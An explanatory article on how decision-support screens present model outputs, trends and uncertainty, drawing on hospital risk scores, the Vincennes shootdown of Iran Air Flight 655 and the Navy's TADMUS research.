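# Presenting trends and uncertainty of AI model outputs in decision-support interfaces

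## What a decision-support display shows

A decision aid gives a person information or advice but leaves the decision to them. Hospitals use decision aids to identify patients who are getting worse, refineries use them to monitor temperatures and pressures, and warships and airliners also carry them. Many now contain a machine-learning model that turns measurements into an estimate or a warning. The person who uses the aid, such as a nurse, pilot or plant controller, is its operator. Operators get most of what they know about the model's work from the screen, and designers disagree about how much it should show. Some would show only the latest output, while others would add how the output has been changing or how uncertain it is.

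A decision-support display can show a raw value, which is a sensor reading or model output at one moment with no further calculation. From a series of raw values, software can calculate derived quantities, such as the rate of change, the margin to a limit, or the time left before the value reaches that limit. The trend is the direction and course of the value over time, which a display can show as an arrow, a word or a plotted history. A projection is an estimate of the value at a later time. Confidence is the model's own estimate of the probability that its output is right. A recommendation, the last step before a decision, names an action.

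*Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (Sheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 papers on screens for health professionals and similarly separates a model's inputs, its outcome and its confidence in that outcome. This distinction is easy to lose in practice. A ward screen may show a heart rate and a risk score side by side in the same typeface, even though the heart rate is a measurement and the risk score is calculated from many measurements.

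### One patient, six displays

In an invented example, a hospital model estimates every hour the probability that a patient will deteriorate within the next 12 hours. It gives 0.31 at 10:00, 0.38 at 11:00 and 0.47 at 12:00. Each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of about 0.06, so roughly two in three estimates fall within 0.06 of the figure an error-free model would give. The errors are independent from one hour to the next. The hospital has set the alert threshold at 0.50.

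The Stanford Hospital system described in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* uses 31 clinical measures to recalculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. It alerts the patient's nurse and physician when the score reaches 65.

At noon the invented hospital could put the same data in front of a nurse in at least six ways.

| Display | What the nurse sees at 12:00 | What the nurse must still work out |
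|---|---|---|
| Bare number | 0.47 | Whether the risk is rising, how fast, and how exact the figure is |
| Arrow | 0.47, arrow up | How fast, since when, and whether the rise is bigger than the error |
| Plotted history | Points at 0.31, 0.38 and 0.47 | The rate, and where the line is heading |
| Rate | 0.47, rising 0.08 per hour | How long the rise has lasted, and whether it is speeding up |
| Band | 0.47, range 0.35 to 0.59 | The direction, and what to do about a range that straddles 0.50 |
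| Alert | Nothing, because 0.47 is below 0.50 | Everything, including that there is something to look at |

A number shown alone requires the most mental work. Trujillo (1994), in *Effects of Historical and Predictive Information*, a NASA study of airline pilots, noted that a pilot reading a plain gauge must judge how quickly the pointer is moving, whether it is speeding up or slowing down, and how far it is from the alert range before deciding whether there is a problem and how long there is to deal with it. A nurse who wants to do the same with a risk score needs the earlier readings, and has to remember them if the screen no longer shows them. Smallman and Cook (2013), in *Proactive Supervisory Decision Support from Trend-Based Monitoring of Autonomous and Automated Systems*, describe nuclear plant operators who printed out their control screens and wrote later values on the paper to rebuild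 the history that the displays left out. Sheng and colleagues also note that a clinician may be unable to tell whether a predicted probability is high without knowing what the model predicts for other patients.

Even an arrow, which seems the simplest remedy, requires someone to decide when it appears. The two hourly steps here are 0.07 and 0.09, hardly larger than the error in a single reading, so an arrow that appears at any rise will often be responding to noise. The plotted history avoids that decision and leaves the nurse to judge the trend. Trujillo points out that past values are known exactly, while a prediction may be less accurate the further ahead it reaches. That needs little qualification for an oil gauge, but a plot of risk scores is an exact record only of what the model put out. The patient's actual risk at 10:00 remains an estimate.

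The rate is (0.47 − 0.31) ÷ 2 hours = 0.08 per hour. If the score keeps rising in a straight line, it will cross the alert level in 0.03 ÷ 0.08 hours, or about 22 minutes, and reach 0.55 at 13:00. These figures are useful at noon, but they rest on three readings and the assumption that the rise stays linear. The rate also has its own error, which a display of "0.08 per hour" alone doesn't show.

The designer draws the band 1.96 standard deviations either side of 0.47, which should capture the error-free figure about 95 times in 100. Some medical tools already show such a band. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) compares two calculators for head injury. CRASH gives a hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% risk of death or severe disability at six months, with an interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. IMPACT gives only a point estimate. How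 much the width matters depends on where the decision threshold lies. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* points out that an interval from 0.3 to 0.95 may be harmless if all of it counts as high risk. The nurse's band is narrower but harder to act on, because it contains the alert level. If the error follows a bell curve, about 31% of the distribution lies above 0.50.

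Users have nothing to interpret until an alert sounds, which is appealing but dangerous, because a problem can develop unseen. Trujillo describes Eastern Airlines flight 855, on which missing O-rings let oil leak from the engines. The crew had already shut down one engine after a low-oil alert. The oil in the other two then fell for 15 to 20 minutes before their alerts came on, too late to prevent a near-catastrophic failure. When an alert does sound, it doesn't show how the score reached the threshold. If the invented patient reaches 0.55 at 13:00, the nurse gets the same signal as for a patient whose score jumped from 0.10 on one odd reading. Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, interviewed 15 nurses and doctors at two Brisbane hospitals and heard of one such case, in which a single unusually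 high breathing rate raised the score and set off an unnecessary alert.

All six versions are status displays, which describe what is happening. A command display gives an instruction, such as "call the emergency team". Many real systems mix the two. The Stanford alert, for example, came with instructions to hold a structured huddle and go through a checklist. People's preference seems to depend on their job. The Brisbane doctors found the hospital's score, a scale from 0 to 8 and above, arbitrary compared with the probability of a specific event. The nurses were less keen on probabilities and cared more about how they should respond to each score.

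### Three trends that look alike

A rising line on the screen shows that the model's output is increasing. Users may read it as "the patient is getting worse", but the output can rise without the patient's condition worsening. The model's confidence can also change separately from its output. In the running example, the output rises while the error stays at 0.06, so the confidence does not change. If the output had stayed at 0.47 while old blood results went out of date and the error grew to 0.10, the confidence would have fallen.

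The confusion is worst when a display shows confidence as its main figure. Suppose a shipboard model labels a radar contact "hostile" with confidence 0.60, then 0.70, then 0.80. The aircraft may have turned towards the ship, or it may have held its course and come close enough for the radar to get a clearer signal. An officer who reads the rise as growing aggression is mistaking the model's confidence for a measure of the aircraft's behaviour.

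There is good evidence that model outputs change when patients' conditions have not. In *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data*, Keoliya, Choi and colleagues (2025) measured how much risk scores swing over short periods. They took pairs of moments no more than ten minutes apart, divided the change in the score by the time between them, and averaged the results. They chose the ten-minute limit with clinical experts because abrupt swings within that time would be medically implausible. When the task was to predict dangerously high blood potassium, the average was 0.0092 for a random forest (a standard model built from many decision trees) and 10.67 for Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose language model used without further training, which is over a thousand times as high.

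Yet the language model was better at telling patients apart. Its AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a patient who will have the event above one who will not, was 0.72, against 0.65 for the other model. A designer who looked only at the usual accuracy figures would therefore not know that a trend arrow on this output would flicker. An output can also move too little. One version of GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, reached an AUROC of 0.78 with a swing that rounded to 0.0000. An arrow on that score would hardly ever move, even when the patient's condition changed.

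Staff can also influence the score. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports on a study of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial score for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspects that some of the health data used for the score reflects clinicians' suspicion that the patient has sepsis. If so, a rising line may partly result from a doctor's growing worry, and a doctor who treats it as independent confirmation counts the same evidence twice.

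### Calibration and the two kinds of uncertainty

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. If a model gives 100 patients a 0.47 risk of deteriorating and about 47 of them do, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 30 do, it overstates the risk. Riley and colleagues tested a model that predicts the return of breast cancer on new patients and found that it understated the risk. Patients given a risk of 0.2 had an actual risk somewhere between about 0.25 and 0.45.

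A score can be well calibrated without being useful. On a ward where one patient in ten deteriorates, a model that gives every patient a risk score of 0.10 is perfectly calibrated but does not help staff decide whom to visit first.

Uncertainty has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, and more training would not remove it. In an example from Riley and colleagues, a doctor explains a 0.3 risk of death within five years by saying that of 100 people like the patient, about 30 will die in that time and 70 will not, and nobody can tell which group the patient will be in. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. To show its size, Riley and colleagues built two models of the same kind to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, one using data from 40,830 patients and the other from 500. The model built from 500 patients put one patient's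 risk at 0.24, with a 95% interval from about 0.08 to 0.58.

The 0.47 in the running example already expresses aleatoric uncertainty, since the patient will either deteriorate or not. The 0.06 is also aleatoric, because it represents noise that varies with each set of measurements. Gaps in the model's training would probably push all three readings the same way. A band on a screen looks the same in either case, but the sensible response differs. Measuring again helps with noise but does little for a kind of patient that was rare in the training data, where the nurse does better to look for evidence from outside the model.

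### What the operator makes of it

Situation awareness means perceiving the relevant facts, understanding them and anticipating what comes next. Human-factors researchers, following the engineer Mica Endsley, treat these as three levels. A nurse who reads a model output of 0.47 is at the first level. The nurse reaches the second by seeing that this is high for this patient and has climbed all morning, and the third by expecting it to pass 0.50 within the hour. Displaying a projection does not by itself bring the nurse to the third level. A nurse who reads "0.55 at 13:00" with no idea where the figure came from has only perceived another number, and may be no better able to notice when it is wrong.

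Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. In a review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley call overreliance misuse and attribute both monitoring failures and biased decisions to it. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. They also describe the opposite failure, disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Appropriate reliance means following the aid when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. If 80 of 100 alerts are correct, a nurse who acts on all of them errs 20 times, and one who ignores them all errs 80 times. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and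 the aid's real capabilities, so a user's trust can be badly calibrated even when the model itself is well calibrated.

A display's form seems to affect how people rely on it. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, had 27 pilots fly simulated approaches in icing conditions. Accurate advice helped pilots whether they used a status display or a command display. With inaccurate advice, they did worse than with no aid, especially when they used a command display.

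There are three views on what a decision-support display should show. Smallman and Cook hold that software should compute trends and rates because people do it slowly and badly by eye. Riley and colleagues hold that displays should show a model's uncertainty, though not to every patient by default. The third view is that a display should show only what the decision needs, since every added figure takes time to read and can be misread. These views differ largely on empirical questions: whether operators make more errors when they must derive quantities themselves, whether seeing uncertainty improves their decisions, which forms of display they read correctly, and how they are affected when the displayed trend or confidence is wrong.

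## The case for computing trends and rates for the operator

A computer that stores every reading can calculate a rate of change continuously. A person has to read the value, remember it and the time, read it again later, check that both readings belong to the same patient or aircraft, and then subtract. None of these steps needs expert judgement, and a busy person can make a mistake at any of them. Smallman and Cook's criticism of judging trends by eye applies most strongly to an operator who is also doing something else.

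Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, argue for computing trends for the operator in naval air defence. A ship's officers have to decide whether each approaching aircraft is a threat. With complete data they would use about twelve variables for each one, including speed, altitude, course, country of origin and radar emissions. Five suspicious aircraft would therefore mean up to 60 values, many of them changing, and an officer who wanted to know which way they were changing would also have to remember the old values. Hutchins and colleagues conclude that this load easily exceeds human capacity.

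They also argue that the current value may not be enough even for someone who reads it correctly. Officers generally don't regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat, and they are more suspicious of one below 10,000. Many aircraft fly between those heights, where altitude alone is weak evidence of whether an aircraft is a threat. The direction and rate of change can help an officer judge what such an aircraft is doing and what it will do next. If so, a display without the trend omits evidence that the operator can get only by watching the altitude and remembering earlier values.

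Computing a trend also takes very little of the decision away from the operator. An arrow that shows an aircraft climbing is a status display, and the officer still has to decide what the climb means. Hutchins and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of a change isn't always obvious. A low-flying aircraft may slow down to get better targeting information, or its pilot may have an innocent reason. Software can calculate the loss of speed but can't determine which explanation is right.

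### Iran Air Flight 655

Two incidents led the US Navy to this research. In May 1987, the commander of the frigate USS Stark held fire on an approaching aircraft because he did not believe it was a threat, and it attacked his ship. On 3 July 1988, the captain of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, for a threat and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

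The main official record is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added endorsements, which are covering letters with their own views. The investigators had unusually good data because Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a ship's radar, computers, displays and missiles, and its tapes recorded the airliner's position, speed and altitude second by second.

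When the radar on Vincennes picked up Flight 655 at 06:47 GMT, 47 nautical miles away, the crew was already fighting Iranian gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship heeled sharply as it made a full turn at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear. Bandar Abbas was both a military and a civilian airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. An identification supervisor checked the aircraft's transponder, a device that sends a code in response to radio queries, and got one that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had left his equipment set to the airfield's position for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away, so the code may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

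The crew broadcast repeated warnings and got no reply. Captain W. C. Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first learning that the aircraft might be a threat. He turned the firing key at 06:54:05, and the first missile left 17 seconds later. The airliner had been climbing since take-off and was at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the ship, when the missiles hit it.

Rogers had heard that the aircraft was descending, mainly from the tactical information coordinator, who passed data on aircraft to the command team over an internal voice circuit. The coordinator testified that he spoke in every gap on the circuit because he feared the gunboats were distracting the officers from the aircraft. Investigators estimated that he first reported falling altitude 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. The officer in charge of air defence, who sat next to Rogers, accepted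 the reports and passed them on.

The design of the displays made this hard to catch. Four screens, each 42 inches square, showed the captain and his senior officers a map with a symbol for every ship and aircraft and a line for its course and speed. These screens could not show altitude in real time. To find it, someone had to select the aircraft at a console and read a small text panel called the character read-out, which listed altitude in digits among nine other kinds of data, such as course, speed and range. Rogers kept his own screen and read-out on the gunboats, so he depended on what people told him about the aircraft.

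The U.S. Department of Defense report compares the altitudes on the tapes with those that crew members remembered. The table shows what three of them recalled, in feet.

| Distance from ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes | Air tracker | Air intercept controller | Tactical information coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 | 7,000 | – | 9,000 | – |
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 | – | – |
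| 15 | 11,000 | – | 7,700 | 11,000 |
| 10 | 12,950 | 7,800 | 7,000–8,000 | 10,000 |

All three remembered a descent. The tracker and the controller placed the aircraft too high at first and too low later, so they remembered a climb of several thousand feet as a descent. The tracker told investigators that he could not get the figure of 7,800 feet out of his mind. Some of these memories may have formed after the missiles struck. The investigators concluded that another crew member, who also remembered 7,800 feet, had seen the altitude of the wreckage 33 seconds after the hit. Later memories can't explain the whole error, because several people had heard the reports of a descent before the launch.

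The tapes recorded the airliner climbing from 11,400 feet at 06:53:31 to 12,950 feet at 06:54:22, when the first missile launched, a rate of about 1,800 feet per minute. Two glances at the read-out ten seconds apart would have shown a difference of only about 300 feet in a five-digit number. To notice the climb, a crew member had to remember the first number through gunfire, shouting and a violent turn. A computer that already had both numbers could have displayed "ascending, 1,800 feet per minute".

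The mistaken claim that the aircraft was descending persisted after the emergency. The ship's message afterwards gave the aircraft's altitude as 7,800 feet and descending, and its speed as 445 knots. Crowe then told the public that the plane had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later contrasted his statement with Fogarty's finding that the plane was climbing.

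Fogarty recommended that the Navy reassess the design of the large screens so that operators could choose to display altitude, a raw value, on them. Crowe asked the Navy to examine a way of showing "ascending" or "descending" there, which is a derived quantity. He and the Secretary of Defense had visited a mock-up of the Aegis control room, and it seemed to their "inexperienced eyes" that a captain needed the vital data separated from the rest and put on the large screen, so that he did not have to keep shifting his attention between displays.

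### Was the display to blame?

Crist attributed the coordinator's error to stress, fatigue and expectation, and did not think the read-out had misled anyone. In his endorsement he pointed out that the coordinator's console would have shown a steady climb, so the coordinator could not have been reporting from the data in front of him. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist had advised the investigators on a process they called "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is convinced of what is happening may reject information that doesn't fit. The coordinator was convinced that an F-14 was coming in to attack, and an attacking aircraft might be expected to dive.

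This is a serious objection, but it is compatible with the display explanation. The read-out showed one number at a time, so an operator had to compare successive numbers to see a climb. An operator who expects a dive and has no displayed trend to correct him can assume the direction he expects. A clear arrow might have been harder to misread, although someone convinced enough can disregard an arrow too.

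A harder problem for the trend argument is that a single altitude reading should have exposed the error. The tapes showed more than 12,000 feet, so one look at the number would have contradicted the report of 7,800. Crist criticised the air-defence officer because the read-out on the console directly in front of him would have revealed the mistake. The officer said he had no reason to doubt reliable colleagues. The command team most clearly lacked any altitude information where they were already looking. Fogarty's plain number on the large screen might have served them almost as well as Crowe's "ascending", although a word would have been quicker to check against a spoken report of "descending".

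The frigate USS Sides, which was about 18 miles to the east and not in the gun battle, provides a rough comparison. Several of her crew remembered the aircraft climbing to 10,000 or 11,000 feet, and her captain, David Carlson, judged it no threat to his ship. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*, he thought the track had not behaved like a combat aircraft. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* reports that he assessed it as a civilian airliner but didn't pass this on because he assumed Vincennes had a better picture. The Sides crew followed the climb under far less pressure, which fits Crist's emphasis on stress. It also fits the claim that people can derive trends themselves only when they have attention to spare. The two ships had different equipment, so the comparison can't separate these explanations.

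Fogarty's team also suggested that someone might have confused distance with altitude. If the coordinator called out only the distance as the aircraft approached, "eleven, ten, nine" could have sounded like 11,000, 10,000 and 9,000 feet. He might also have swapped the two numbers on his own read-out. Two details fit this explanation well. Crist describes the reported descent as 1,000 feet per mile, exactly the rate produced by mistaking miles for thousands of feet, and the coordinator remembered an altitude of 10,000 feet at ten miles. There is no proof that this happened, but if it did, a labelled trend beside the aircraft's symbol would have addressed the mistake directly.

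The best-known rival explanation concerns the aircraft's track number, the four-digit label crews use for each contact. Vincennes first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474, while Sides reported it as 4131. The Aegis computer matched the two tracks and kept 4131. The British ship HMS Manchester then reported a friendly strike aircraft as 4474. That aircraft was over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, Rogers asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the friendly jet.

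The tapes provide some support for this. They show that an operator on Vincennes selected track 4474 for five seconds, when its speed was 448 knots. Crew members remembered the airliner's speed as 445 to 450 knots, but it was actually about 380. *The Vicennes incident*, a study from the Naval Postgraduate School, examines whether mixed-up numbers could explain the confusion over the flight path. A thesis abstract reproduced in The Black Vault's *The Shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655* reports that quantitative analysis supported Rogers's argument about a track-number problem and a second aircraft.

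The U.S. Department of Defense report rejects the idea of a track crossover because it found that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but the theory depends on the reuse of 4474. The timing is a stronger objection. The timeline places the five-second selection in the minute beginning at 06:52, and track 4474 disappeared from the ship's system 40 seconds after the selection. It was therefore gone by about 06:53:40, at or before the start of the coordinator's reports of a descent. Its altitude during the selection was 11,900 feet, far from the remembered 7,800. The investigators couldn't use console records to determine whether a crossover had occurred, because the tapes did not preserve what Rogers and his air-defence officer had selected. A mix-up could explain the wrong speed, and perhaps an early report of descent, but it doesn't explain the coordinator's repeated reports about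 4131.

If the track-number theory is right, a crew member who looked up 4474 would have seen a correct trend arrow for the wrong aircraft. Crowe's suggestion avoids this if the word "ascending" appears next to the aircraft's symbol on the map, because an officer can then find the aircraft by its position instead of its number.

Even a perfect display might not have changed the decision. Crowe thought altitude alone was unlikely to have settled the issue. The aircraft had come from a military airfield, was heading straight for the ship and had ignored every warning. He wrote that at nine miles and 13,000 feet, it was still low enough to attack. Rogers testified that altitude was one piece of information among many. Fogarty's list of the main reasons for the decision has 16 entries, one of which combines falling altitude, rising speed and closing distance.

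Crist disagreed, and called the final report of a rapid descent possibly "pivotal". Some of the evidence supports him. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles if the aircraft did not turn away, but he held fire, a delay that Crist connects with the lack of electronic signals from the aircraft. Rogers was evidently still open to evidence that the aircraft was not hostile. Fogarty's report also calls altitude one of the most useful indicators of a lack of hostile intent. Seeing that the aircraft was climbing could have given Rogers a reason to wait, but he had less than a minute to act on it.

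Some later accounts change the story by saying that Aegis itself identified the aircraft. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that Aegis correctly identified it as a civilian airliner but the crew rejected the answer. They use the case to illustrate algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject sound automated advice. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, instead draw a lesson about overtrust, writing that Aegis first identified the aircraft as military and later as civilian, while its operators kept to the first answer.

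Neither account matches the investigation. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this remained a matter for human judgement. The crew interpreted a transponder code as an F-14's, and an operator then added the "F-14" label to the large screen. The computer held an accurate track and the airliner's real transponder code, 6760. Any aircraft can transmit that class of code, so it could not prove that this one was civilian. Fogarty did think that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data, which is the closest the report comes to the version in Kahn and colleagues. But Aegis gave the crew no recommendation to accept or refuse. The case is evidence about how people handle correct raw values under pressure, but it provides little evidence about whether they trust a machine's conclusions.

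### The TADMUS decision support system

The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the resulting display system and a test with experienced officers. The system was designed for the commanding officer and the tactical action officer, who work as a pair at the centre of air-defence decisions.

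The researchers first ran simulations with the Navy's existing displays, and experienced officers sometimes lost track of the situation. They remembered aircraft as descending when they were ascending, or as approaching when they were moving away. They confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033 and attached past events to the wrong aircraft. Some kept their first assessment of a threat throughout a scenario regardless of new information, and others relied on old intelligence or on their experience of similar aircraft. Trained officers thus made the kinds of mistakes proposed by the rival accounts of Vincennes, even though they were in a laboratory and not under fire. This strengthens the case against the old displays more than any single reconstruction of the 1988 incident could. It doesn't show that missing trends caused all these errors, since an altitude arrow wouldn't help an officer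 who had confused two track numbers.

An analysis of how officers made decisions shaped the design. In 87% of the exchanges of information about the situation, officers matched what they saw to patterns they already knew. In another 12%, they built a story to explain observations that didn't fit. Morrison and colleagues therefore wanted displays that made patterns easy to recognise, with a slower, more detailed display for the puzzling cases. They decided against filtering the data or processing it extensively, and left as much of the decision as possible to the officers.

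The altitude trend arrow is the simplest result of this approach. It appears in each aircraft's text panel and shows whether altitude is increasing, constant or decreasing. Officers using the conventional systems had to infer the direction. The arrow shows neither a rate nor a prediction, so it adds very little to read. It would have shown anyone who looked at it whether Flight 655 was climbing or descending, which was the disputed question, without requiring them to remember an earlier altitude.

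The track profile is a side view that plots an aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship and replays the aircraft's path each time an officer selects it. It also marks the ranges and altitudes at which the aircraft's weapons could reach the ship and the ship's weapons could reach the aircraft. The display is meant to reduce the load on officers' short-term memory and help them recognise typical flight paths, such as that of an airliner climbing after take-off.

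In *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System*, Rummel (1995) showed experienced officers an earlier version that plotted altitude, speed or distance over the previous 12 minutes and listed alerts such as "Descending rapidly". The altitude scale ran from zero to 40,000 feet, so Flight 655's climb from 900 feet at first detection to 12,950 feet at launch would have filled about 30% of the plot's height, and no one could have taken it for a dive. The 1,550 feet it gained in the last 51 seconds would have filled about 4%. A long history is good for recognising a flight path, but an arrow or a computed rate may be better for noticing what has happened in the last minute.

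Another TADMUS panel, the basis for assessment, deals with expectation. It lists the evidence for and against the current view of an aircraft as a threat or a non-threat, along with what is unknown and what an officer must assume to accept that view. For Flight 655, the evidence for a threat might have included the shared airfield, the direct approach and the unanswered warnings. The climb, the civilian air corridor and the absence of fighter radar signals would have counted against it. Morrison and colleagues intended the list to draw attention to facts that contradict the favoured explanation. A trend is more useful in a list like this because the officer sees it as evidence about whether the aircraft is a threat, rather than as another figure in a panel.

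The experiment used eight expert teams in a simulated control room. Each team worked through four peacekeeping scenarios with many aircraft, little time and ambiguous behaviour. In two scenarios the team had only its usual displays, and in the other two it also had the new system. Each team first had training and two practice runs. The researchers varied the order of scenarios and displays to limit the effects of practice.

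At set times, the researchers asked each team to name the contacts of greatest tactical interest and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams using the new system identified significantly more of the critical contacts at the early and middle checks. At the late check the results differed little, perhaps because the dangerous contacts had become obvious. Identifying critical contacts earlier leaves more time to choose and coordinate a response.

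Teams with the system were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They did not warn more aircraft or illuminate more of them with fire-control radar, which officers consider provocative. Several experts said these might be poor measures of performance, because a commander who understands the situation clearly may have good reason not to provoke an ambiguous aircraft.

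The recordings of team conversations give the most direct evidence about speed and altitude. About a fifth of all messages were requests or attempts to clear something up. With the system available, clarifications about speed, altitude, electronic signals and the overall tactical picture became less common. Clarifications about matters the system didn't display, such as an aircraft's response to a warning, did not change in frequency. This pattern suggests that the officers were getting the information from the screen. Morrison and colleagues call the fall in clarifying messages significant in their abstract, but in their comparison of message types they report differences only for exchanges of sensor data and for messages that linked separate pieces of data.

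Officers rated the system's usefulness at 5.97 out of 7, and observers found them attending to it in 66% of samples taken at one-minute intervals. They used the track summary, the track profile and a panel of planned responses most. Commanding officers and tactical action officers both said that the track profile gave them important information that was not readily available on their current systems. These results suggest that experts will consult a plotted history when they have one, but they don't measure how it affects their decisions.

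The main weakness of this evidence for showing trends is that the researchers lacked the resources to test the modules separately. Teams received a track history, current data, priorities, alerts, planned responses and lists of evidence all at once, in addition to their existing displays. Any of these, or the extra screen space, could have produced the gains. Isolating the effect of trends requires an experiment in which the displays differ only in the trend information, and other researchers have run controlled tests of that kind.

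The teams also used an older version than the one described in the paper. It lacked the built-in map and included a panel that compared an aircraft with known types. The designers later dropped the panel because officers disliked it and did not use it as intended. The paper mentions the altitude arrow when describing the newer version but reports no separate result for its effect. The sample was also small, with only eight teams, all of them experts. Morrison and colleagues suggest that less experienced officers might benefit more, but they did not test any.

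The reported results also do not include how many neutral aircraft teams wrongly attacked. They cover whether teams found critical contacts early and defended the ship in time, which would have helped the crew of the Stark, but avoiding another Flight 655 depends on recognising that a suspicious aircraft is harmless. On this point, the results include only the opinions of the officers, who rated the list of evidence highly as a way to avoid firing on friendly or neutral aircraft.

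## The case for showing how sure the model is

A ship's radar measures altitude well enough that an officer who reads the trend correctly has little reason to doubt it. A model's output, however, is sometimes wrong, and a wrong output looks the same on screen as a right one. A pilot might read in a manual that an aid is right 70% of the time, but that figure is an average over easy and hard cases. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, argue that operators who know only the average can't decide case by case whether to follow the aid's advice. They think this partly explains why people rely too much on aids or misjudge how far to trust them.

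Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time in easy cases, which make up 60% of all cases, and 40% of the time in hard ones. Overall, it is right 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70% of the time. An operator who is right 80% of the time without help, in both easy and hard cases, should ignore the aid if they know only this average. If the screen shows the aid's confidence in each case, the operator can follow it in the easy cases and work alone in the hard ones, and will be right 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 86% of the time.

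The gain from showing the aid's confidence depends on the operator and the aid failing in different cases. An operator who is right in 93% of the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones also averages about 80%, but is more accurate than the aid in both, so gains nothing from seeing its confidence. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022), a presentation on displays for fighter pilots, similarly defines overtrust as the operator believing the aid is better than they are at the task when it is worse.

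The data available to a system may give good reason to doubt its output before it makes any mistake. *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (Price, 2012) gives the example of a satellite navigator, which could base its confidence on the number of satellites it can receive, the strength of their signals and the age of its maps. Price also points out that a navigator with poor data may still suggest a good route. Low confidence is therefore a reason to check the advice.

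### When to act on a probability

Decision theory gives the most precise argument for showing a probability. Suppose acting costs C whether or not the feared event would have happened, and prevents a loss L if it would have. If the event has probability p, doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L. By the cost-loss rule, acting is therefore cheaper when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L.

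Suppose a model gives two patients the same 0.3 risk of deteriorating. One is on a general ward, where hours may pass before anyone else checks on them, so we assign a missed deterioration a loss of 10 units. The other is in a high-dependency unit, where staff would soon notice the problem anyway, so we assign a miss a loss of 2. Calling a doctor has a loss of 1 in either place.

| | Cost of acting (C) | Loss if missed (L) | Threshold (C/L) | Expected cost of doing nothing | Better choice |
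|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ward | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 3 | Act |
| High-dependency unit | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.6 | Do not act |

No single alert threshold suits both nurses. If the hospital sets it above 0.3, the general ward gets no alert and loses an average of 2 units per patient compared with acting. If the hospital sets it lower, the high-dependency nurse who acts on the alert loses 0.4 units per patient.

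The hospital could instead give each ward its own threshold and hide the probability. This works as long as the designer knows the harms involved and they stay stable. But if the only doctor on duty is treating another emergency, calling them away might do 4 units of harm, which raises the general ward's threshold to 0.40. The nurse knows the doctor is busy, but that information probably isn't in the software. The argument for showing the probability is therefore strongest where the stakes change in ways that nobody records.

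The rule also assumes that acting always prevents the loss. If acting works only half the time, the threshold doubles. More seriously, the rule needs a calibrated probability. If only 8 in 100 patients with a displayed risk of 0.3 deteriorate, even the general-ward nurse should not act.

### What an interval adds

Showing how uncertain a calibrated probability is, for example with an interval, doesn't change the best decision for an operator who must choose now and has no other information. Suppose the general-ward patient's risk is either 0.05 or 0.55, with equal chances, and the model can't tell which. The average risk is 0.3. The expected loss from doing nothing is 0.5 × 0.05 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.55 × 10 = 3, the same as if the risk were known to be 0.3, so the nurse should act in either case. The same holds for any interval with the same average, because the expected loss is linear in the probability.

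The interval becomes useful when the nurse can find out more. Suppose a quick blood test would reveal which of the two risks is the true one. The nurse could then leave the low-risk patients alone, with an expected loss of 0.5, and act on the high-risk ones, with a loss of 1. The average loss would be 0.75 instead of 1, so the test is worth up to 0.25 units. In the high-dependency unit it is worth only 0.05. If the two possible risks were 0.25 and 0.35, the test would be worth nothing to either nurse, because both risks are above the ward's threshold and below the unit's. The screen shows 0.3 for either pair of risks, so the nurse needs the interval to tell whether the test is worth ordering.

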